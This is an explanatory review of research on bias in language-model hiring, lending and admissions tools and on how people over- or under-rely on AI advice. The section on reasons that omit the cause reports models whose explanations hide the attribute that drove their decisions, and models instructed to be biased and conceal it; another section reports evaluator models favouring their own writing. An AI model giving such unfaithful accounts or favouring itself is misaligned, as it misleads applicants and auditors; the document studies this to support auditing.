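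This happens partly because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any new application within 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application in that period. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, and even different models will tend to reject the same people if they give similar weight to the same results. In 142 pairs of employers, both used at least one identical model, which would give an applicant the same score at each. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations. But an applicant would still need to try 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

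For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections were consistent with the companies deciding independently. However, the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in lasting ways, so even a fair test of a lasting quality would reject some people repeatedly. The researchers' study is therefore strong evidence that one vendor's rejections are correlated, but weaker evidence that the people that vendor rejected everywhere were good candidates.

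### Names, neighbourhoods and wording

A paired audit detects only the effects of what researchers change. A model that ignores an applicant's stated race may still respond to a proxy, a detail that tends to go with race, such as a name or an address. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested this with real US mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each application, giving 8,373 pairs, and changed only the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents and its income relative to the surrounding metropolitan area. They took the new figures from mostly White areas in the same housing market with similar incomes, so that the income figure changed little.

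Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a White neighbourhood. These were small models, and the prompts contained no credit scores, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than a lender's system would. The prompts also stated the minority percentage outright, a much more obvious cue than a postcode.

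Names are imperfect cues too. *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes that the names in these audits also suggest social class, so changing a name may change the person's apparent class as well as their apparent race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) signalled the same groups through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and found that conclusions about bias depended on the signal.

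The wording of a job posting can also bias how models judge candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied this wording while holding candidates' qualifications fixed. Six small models gave women lower recommendation scores when postings used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". The effect size was 0.309 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two sets of scores don't overlap. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" reduced the scores of non-White candidates more strongly, with effect sizes from 0.646 to 0.758.

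The result for race is more convincing than the one for gender because the paired postings had the same job titles. In the gender experiment, the titles changed along with the wording, for example from Patient Care Coordinator to Senior Sales Strategist, so the models may have been responding partly to stereotypes about occupations. The researchers also traced most of the bias to the explicit label of the candidate's race or gender, so it may be weaker when a model is given only a name. Still, an employer that tests its model with one neutral posting could miss a bias that appears when a manager words the next posting differently.

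### A preference for AI-written applications

Audits of hiring tools have concentrated on race and gender, but models can also be biased toward their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. When evaluating the résumés, the models favored their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. On the paper's measure, this self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

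A standard paired audit would not have found this, because when researchers change only the name on a résumé, both versions still have the same writer.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, the most favored writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.45 points above the average. Adding the CV reduced the largest average advantage to 0.12 points. The models' preference for their own letters varied from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5.

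These effects are small next to the average difference of 2.25 points between strong and moderate candidates, but they matter near a cut-off. In the worst combination of models, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letters. The evaluators also consistently gave lower scores to letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop, so this bias could disadvantage applicants who don't pay for a better model. Much of the preference came from measurable features of style, such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement.

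### Reasons that omit the cause

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could find bias in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions by reading a language model's explanations for them. They had a language model suggest attributes that might affect decisions, then created two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. They counted the attribute as an unstated bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model being tested cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

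All seven models tested showed unintended biases. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by their creditworthiness in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models approved applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, without citing the tone. Writing style can be a proxy for education or first language, and an audit limited to race and gender would miss this bias.

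To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to be biased in 40 different ways and hide it, and the method detected 34 of these biases. Its main weakness is that it depends on language models to write the variations and judge the explanations, and the judge agreed with human annotators only 84% of the time. Mentioning an attribute in an explanation also doesn't necessarily make the decision fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often than the other models, but in university admissions it sometimes used them as an argument for accepting the applicant.

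A model's stated reasons can also be biased when its decisions are not. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral-7B denied both versions of an application at almost the same rate. But among applications from Hispanic areas in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% with the original neighbourhood and 7.7% with a White one. Comparing approval rates alone would have missed this difference. It matters because an applicant can correct or dispute a specific reason, such as too much debt, but can do very little about "Other".

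### Bias in the other direction

In several recent audits, models favored women and minorities. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, all thirteen models released from 2024 onward either had no significant race gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. Most favored women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap in race or gender. Among the unstated biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found, all 22 gender biases favored women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favored minorities.

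Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to train models to behave better have reversed the earlier bias. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence for the earlier bias comes from one 2023 model. A model that favors a group in one task also may not favor it in another. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favor of Black names in their audit, is also the model that denied mortgages much more often in minority neighbourhoods.

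Even within hiring, the direction of gender bias depends on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar a man would get. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues also found a pay gap in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026). They asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, with each model acting once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

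Part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same adjectives and tested four models, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models when they were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were prompted to act as a senior expert. Lending shows a similar split between decisions and amounts. Five of the seven models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested approved loans more often for women, whereas most models in Lerman and Dover's loan scenario recommended larger sums for men.

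The form of the answer also affects audit results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. But switching from rating applicants one at a time to ranking them against each other changed the results about as much as demographics did. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit methods on ten leading models. The methods detected bias but mostly disagreed about which models were most biased.

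A bank therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a fair loan assistant. It has to audit the model with its own prompt and application forms, and measure the output its officers will use. If that output is a sum of money, an audit of approvals could show the wrong direction of bias.

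## How people come to rely on a model's advice

A biased or mistaken recommendation usually harms an applicant only if the loan officer acts on it. A bank can't tell from its ordinary records how often the advice changes an officer's decision, because they contain the model's figure and the officer's final figure but not what the officer would have decided alone.

### First answer, advice, final answer

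Experimenters avoid this problem by having participants answer a question, see the advice and then give a final answer. Psychologists call this procedure the judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this kind of sequence.

Only cases in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both, are informative. They give rates for over-reliance and under-reliance:

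over-reliance rate = switches to wrong advice / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

under-reliance rate = wrong first answers kept / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

A bank that never records its loan officers' decisions before they see the model's recommendations can only compare their final decisions with the model's. The simplest measure is the overall acceptance rate, the share of recommendations an officer follows, but it is misleading. Suppose two officers review the same 200 loan recommendations, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong.

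| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 160 | 144 | 160 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 30 | 14 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 87% | 87% |
| Share of the model's errors missed | 75% | 35% |
| Correct final decisions, out of 200 | 154 | 186 |

Both officers agree with the model 87% of the time, but Officer A misses three quarters of its errors, while Officer B misses about a third. Officer A does worse than the model alone, because she corrects 10 wrong recommendations but overturns 16 right ones. If the model's errors mainly affect one group of applicants, most of the 30 errors she misses will affect that group too.

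The 75% still doesn't measure the model's influence. Officer A might have made 12 of those 30 mistakes without the model, in which case its advice caused the other 18. The only way to tell the two groups apart is to record Officer A's answers before showing the advice.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's advice may also change how much they rely on it. In most real systems the recommendation comes first, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on a model more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Laboratory studies may therefore understate reliance in the workplace. Their participants also differ from workplace users, since 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues,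 2025) adds that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when a clinical model is useful to the clinician.

### Trust that starts high

Whether people learn how reliable a model is depends heavily on whether anyone tells them when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) showed this with four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

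The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for the right answer half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how often the participant ended up agreeing with it.

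In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. The fifth question in both was one the student had felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which made the adviser's task much harder because it meant talking the student out of a right answer. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, compared a model with human advisers, and gave everyone feedback.

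| Experiment | Feedback | Persuaded by helpful adviser | Persuaded by mixed adviser | Persuaded by unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure of first answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, unsure of first answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, model as adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
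| 4, human as adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people received feedback, they followed a model with a good record much more than one with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. The unhelpful model's 10-point lead in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance. Still, about half the students gave up a correct answer they were sure of after a model that had been wrong four times in a row advised a different one.

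Accurate feedback about a model's past advice can make people more vulnerable to its first mistake. In the third experiment, the helpful model's fifth piece of advice was false, and it persuaded 67% of the students who had seen proof of the model's good record, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

Jones and colleagues expected participants to be wary at first and to trust the model more as it proved reliable, but trust started high. In the fourth experiment, participants followed the model's advice in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had any track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. In the first experiment, by contrast, the unhelpful model's success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth as participants discovered its errors. The researchers conclude that people lose trust in models rather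 than gain it. That is mostly right, but in the fourth experiment the model's advice was true more often in the first disagreements than in the last. A fairer comparison, which the researchers made afterwards, shows a rise from 74% to 90%.

People can also notice errors without changing how they treat the adviser. In the third experiment, students without feedback resisted false arguments fairly well in the first four conversations, accepting 48% of them compared with 81% of true ones. But students who had been resisting an unhelpful model were no more sceptical of it in the fifth. Even with feedback, students in the first experiment rated the unhelpful model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and then followed it 61% of the time, so a questionnaire alone would have underestimated their reliance on it.

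People who are confident in their own answer seem somewhat less vulnerable to false advice. Across the experiments, models were about equally persuasive for true and false answers when the participant was initially 50% confident. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Self-rated expertise in the subject made no such difference, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Models that flattered the participant in their opening message succeeded more often, but flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

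Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, participants agreed with the model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a preference for machines than it sounds, because the human advisers were other participants who had no special knowledge and had to argue for whichever side they were given. Even when defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. An experienced colleague of the loan officer would probably do better. In the third experiment, a one-line hint from "the LLM assistant" persuaded only 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%, so fluent argument seems to account for much of the effect.

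The participants weren't paid for right answers, and they had all five conversations in one sitting. A real assistant is usually right, so its errors are rarer and harder to learn from than those of an adviser that is always wrong. Still, the condition without feedback is uncomfortably similar to lending, where defaults take years to appear and lenders never find out which refusals were wrong.

Quicker feedback helps, but people still react late. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players chose AI teammates and could mute any that kept answering wrongly. The researchers calculated the best moment for each muting, and players acted later than that 73% of the time, often after the AI had already lost the team points. Eight of the nine teams still scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Over the rounds, the share of wrong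 answers on questions that people and AIs worked on together fell from 28% to 18%.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A loan officer who recognises that she doesn't know enough about a file can ask for more documents or pass it to a colleague. Advice seems to make this recognition less likely. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions because the model nearly always answered them wrongly.

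With nothing at stake, people without the model declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with between 1% and 6% for people with the model. Whether they had to request the advice or it appeared automatically made little difference. Pooled across the experiments that recorded it, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the model to 9.2% with it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 100.

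The fall in correct answers is the most telling result because it implies that people gave up some right answers they already had. If they had relied on the model only when they didn't know the answer, they would have replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers and kept their right ones.

Participants then earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. Under this rule, a question is worth answering only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the last experiment, people without the model declined 39% of questions and got 27% right, which works out to an average loss of about 0.7 cents per question. People who saw the model's advice declined 7% and got 14% right, for an average loss of about 6.5 cents.

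Money did have some effect. With payments, participants asked for advice less often when it was optional, and in all three experiments that included payments, participants with the model gave more correct answers than they did without payments. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that the model affects people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it. But even with money at stake, people with the model never declined more than 8% of questions.

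Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This is true of the results, but the participants' reasoning may still have been sensible. They had little way of knowing that these particular questions were traps, and someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right has a decent reason to believe it. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. If it does, the effect would do little harm on most files and a lot on the few that the model gets wrong.

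### Physicians and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether expertise and training help. Their randomised trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

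Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each colleague was in. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given flawed advice also got the first-choice diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

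These averages understate the effect of an error because only half of the flawed group's cases contained one. If the other three cases were unaffected, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. About 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The same team later tested a way to reduce the problem in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

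Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. The trial can't test that claim, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group without AI advice, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that physicians with a partly wrong assistant do worse than physicians with none. The comparison with unassisted physicians is more important for a hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant. The reply matters less to patients, because a wrong diagnosis harms them whether or not a textbook could have caused the same error.

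Two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) support the reply but also complicate the idea that feedback corrects misplaced trust. The analysis included 105 people in the first experiment and 118 in the second, all of whom were recruited online and said they worked as doctors. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, 30 supposedly labelled by an AI as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

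In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average ratings were 69.5 and 51. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Doctors still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and their average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero.

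These doctors got feedback after every patient, as Jones and colleagues' participants did after every question. But Jones and colleagues told people outright that the adviser had been wrong, while Vinas and colleagues showed outcomes, and no single recovery proves that a label is false. To test the labels, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients across both groups. Following the labels made this harder because it left few "highly sensitive" patients untreated, only about three of the 30 at the average treatment rate in the first experiment.

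Following the labels also made them look correct. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, simply because more of the first group got a drug that worked.

Some of the doctors' deference can be seen as reasonable, since they knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and had no reason to think the AI hadn't been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept this but point out that it doesn't explain the ratings of effectiveness, which the doctors could have based on the recoveries they had seen. In the first experiment, doctors' views of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on their prescribing, which is another sign that reported trust is a poor guide to reliance. The researchers had found the same pattern in 2025 among members of the public, using labels they hadn't described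 as coming from an AI, so people seem to have trouble unlearning a classification whoever made it.

### What explanations add

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that whether an explanation helps a reviewer spot a bad recommendation depends on who reads it. Orson Xu of Columbia University and his colleagues asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from images. Some saw only a model's prediction, while others also saw similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

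*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the model was right, more than the other kinds of help did. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. If these are percentage points relative to diagnosing without help, a model with explanations benefits lay users on balance as long as it is right more than about 61% of the time, even though its errors do more harm than they would without explanations.

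The explanations often made lay people more confident in wrong answers. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because these gave them little to check. These effects didn't require anyone to intend harm, and explanations written to mislead could presumably have larger effects.

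Physicians resisted wrong explanations much better. According to MIT IMES, they also performed best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction and by 17.7% with an added explanation, but DHInsights notes that this difference wasn't statistically significant. Explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

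This seems to contradict the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which trained physicians did follow errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which comes from Xu's department, is more cautious than MIT's account and describes an effect that fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training. The tasks also differed. A physician looking at a skin lesion has evidence that doesn't come from the model and can form an opinion at a glance, while Vinas and colleagues' doctors had only the labels and a running tally of recoveries. Experience probably protects reviewers to the extent that they can check the particular claim, so a loan officer may catch a misread bank statement but accept a bad forecast of bread sales.

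### Rejecting good advice

For a long time researchers worried more about people ignoring algorithms than about people obeying them. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Both findings fit reasonably well with newer evidence that trust starts high and drops when errors become visible, though the drop can go too far.

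Some experts are sceptical from the start. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result and estimated it again. The researchers told some physicians that the result came from a standard dipstick test and others that it was the prediction of a clinically approved AI tool. The stated accuracy was the same for both, with a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected patients.

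For a patient with an even chance of infection, a positive result from either the AI or the dipstick should raise the probability to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third effectively ignored the AI. Overall, physicians responded about correctly to the AI's positive results but gave its negative results too little weight. As a result, they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick.

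The same physicians could also give the evidence too much weight. When the researchers told them that the AI had already used the dipstick result, they still treated a positive dipstick as further support for an infection. With these accuracy figures, counting the result twice would raise the estimated probability of infection from 67% to 80%. The same person can therefore show both under-reliance and over-reliance in a single case.

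A physician might reasonably doubt that an unfamiliar tool is as accurate as described, whereas trust in the dipstick is based on years of practice. But the physicians were asked to assume that the tool was approved, and they clearly used it too little given its stated accuracy. The form of the advice may partly explain why they resisted it when Jones and colleagues' students were so easily swayed. The tool gave only a positive or negative result, much like the one-line hints that persuaded few students.

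Agreement from another source can also make people reject good advice. In the quiz tournament, teams wrote down an answer before seeing suggestions from two AIs. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from a correct suggestion and let a wrong one mislead them 1.7% of the time. But when their first answer was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it, they missed 64.5% of those chances. Strong teams were especially prone to this. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

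People using a model can get disappointing results even when they rely on its advice appropriately. Nature Asia (2026) summarises a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models for medical advice. In 30 conversations the researchers read closely, people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes gave misleading information back. People who rejected the advice after such exchanges may have been right to do so.

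As models improve, unnecessary overrides do more harm. Medical Economics describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. Officer A's 200 loans show how this can happen even with a skilled reviewer. In an approve-or-refuse decision, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them overturn a wrong recommendation. Officer A overrode the model 26 times and was right 10 times, or 38%. That is nearly twice the 20% she would have managed by picking files at random, but the bank still ended up with six fewer correct decisions than if she had followed the model every time.

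The calculation assumes that all mistakes cost the same and that the officer must either approve or refuse. If a wrong approval costs far more than a wrong refusal, her 10 corrections could outweigh her 16 mistakes. She may also have information that the model lacks, for example that the bakery's only competitor is about to close. Huang and colleagues make the same point about physicians, who aren't necessarily wrong to depart from a model's advice when they have such information.

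## How a model's bias reaches the final decision

A bank may have a loan officer review every recommendation its loan assistant makes, to keep any bias from reaching applicants. For this to work, the officer has to notice when a recommendation is biased, form her own judgement independently of the model, and have the time and standing to overrule it.

### How much bias gets past a reviewer

Suppose the model recommends approval for 70% of men and 50% of women with equivalent finances, a gap of 20 percentage points. The officer alone would have a gap of 2 points. She adopts the model's recommendation on a share a of the files and decides the rest as she would have without it. Then:

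final gap = a × (model's gap) + (1 − a) × (reviewer's own gap)

If a is 0.9, the final gap is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 18.2 points, so her review removes less than a tenth of the bias. To reduce the gap to 4 points, she would have to decide about 89% of the files herself, and the bank would have little use for the model.

This assumes that her overrides fall on files at random. If 70% is the right approval rate for both groups, an officer who could recognise the biased refusals would only need to overturn 20 in every 100 women's files, and could follow the model on the rest. The argument for review therefore depends heavily on whether officers can recognise those refusals.

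The share a is also lower than her overall acceptance rate, which includes decisions she would have reached anyway. If she agrees with the model on half the files she decides alone, an acceptance rate of 95% means that a is 0.9.

The formula assumes that a is the same for every group. Suppose instead that the model approves 60% of men and 60% of women, and the officer alone would approve 40% of each. If she adopts the model's recommendation for 90% of men but only 70% of women, she approves 58% of men and 54% of women. The final decisions have a 4-point gap, although the model and the officer would each have approved men and women at equal rates on their own.

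### Résumé screening with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far racial bias in AI recommendations carries over into people's choices. Their analysis covers 528 people in the United States and 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as construction manager) and eight poorly paid (such as housekeeper).

In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. The three picks in each remaining trial were therefore either mostly White or mostly non-White, and the researchers measured how often they were mostly White.

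Participants first chose without AI, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate version copied the strength of the racial preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking résumés. Some participants saw this version reversed to favor non-White candidates.

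| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI favors White candidates | Well-paid jobs: people do | Low-paid jobs: AI favors White candidates | Low-paid jobs: people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, for non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
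| Severe, for non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

The study's best-known figure, that people favored the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time, comes from severe bias in well-paid jobs. Since people always chose at least one candidate from each group, the exact figure of 90.4% means that White candidates got an interview about 95% of the time and the others about 55%. It isn't the share of recommendations people followed or the share of interviews that went to White candidates. Without AI, both groups got an interview about 75% of the time. Moderate bias toward White candidates in well-paid jobs gives rates of 87.5% and 62.5%, an impact ratio of 0.71, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

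The mixing formula also works with rates in place of gaps, so these results give estimates of a. Under severe bias, the estimate is about 0.81 for well-paid jobs and between 0.67 and 0.74 for low-paid ones. Under moderate bias, three of the four estimates are about 1 and the other is 0.83. People resisted the severe bias a little, but they reproduced the moderate bias, which is more realistic, almost in full.

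Participants lost nothing by following the AI's suggestion, because the candidates were nearly tied and participants' pay didn't depend on the choice. The results therefore apply mainly to close calls, where a small bias is also most likely to decide who gets the interview. Probably few participants were professional recruiters, although earlier hiring experience made no detectable difference. The researchers also dropped 429 trials because of an error in the recommendations shown to early participants.

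### Why reviewers miss bias, or see it and follow anyway

No single scenario looked wrong, because the candidate the AI recommended was qualified. The bias existed only in the pattern across many scenarios. The loan officer has the same difficulty, since no file shows what a female applicant would have been offered if she were a man.

She could in principle keep a tally. Suppose the assistant recommends $5,415 less for women, the gap Lerman and Dover found for GPT-5, while loans vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of $30,000. If half the applicants are women, the number of files she needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap is:

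N = (2.8 × 2 × 30,000 / 5,415)² ≈ 960

At eight files a day, that is about six months of perfect record-keeping. Even a 20-percentage-point gap in approval rates would take about 200 files to detect.

An experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023 tested whether explanations help clinicians by exposing an AI model's bad reasoning in a single case. Between April 2022 and January 2023, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports 457 participants, while AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572. The model assessed chest X-rays, and the researchers had deliberately trained some versions to be biased, for example to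 predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| Advice | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the 2.2 points that the heatmaps recovered were not statistically significant. Some heatmaps highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as older patients' low bone density. Clinicians had to work out what the highlighted area was and why it shouldn't matter, but two thirds of participants hadn't known that AI could be systematically biased against groups of patients. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't give the final gap between older and younger patients.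 But it shows that clinicians often failed to filter out a systematic error even when they had the X-ray, history and laboratory results.

Telling reviewers about the bias may not be enough either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if the applicants they picked had solved more sums or returned more money. The professionals worked either alone, with a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" model that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic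 model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often. Without AI they favored women, with the fair model they had no gender preference, and with the generic model they favored men. Their preferences shifted even though they made little use of either model. When the grades of two applicants were far apart, they still chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. If they would otherwise have agreed with the model half the time, a was only about 0.1. That is enough to reverse a small preference when the model's bias is large. For example, if the model favors men by 40 points and the reviewer alone favors women by 2 points, the final decisions favor men by 2.2 points.

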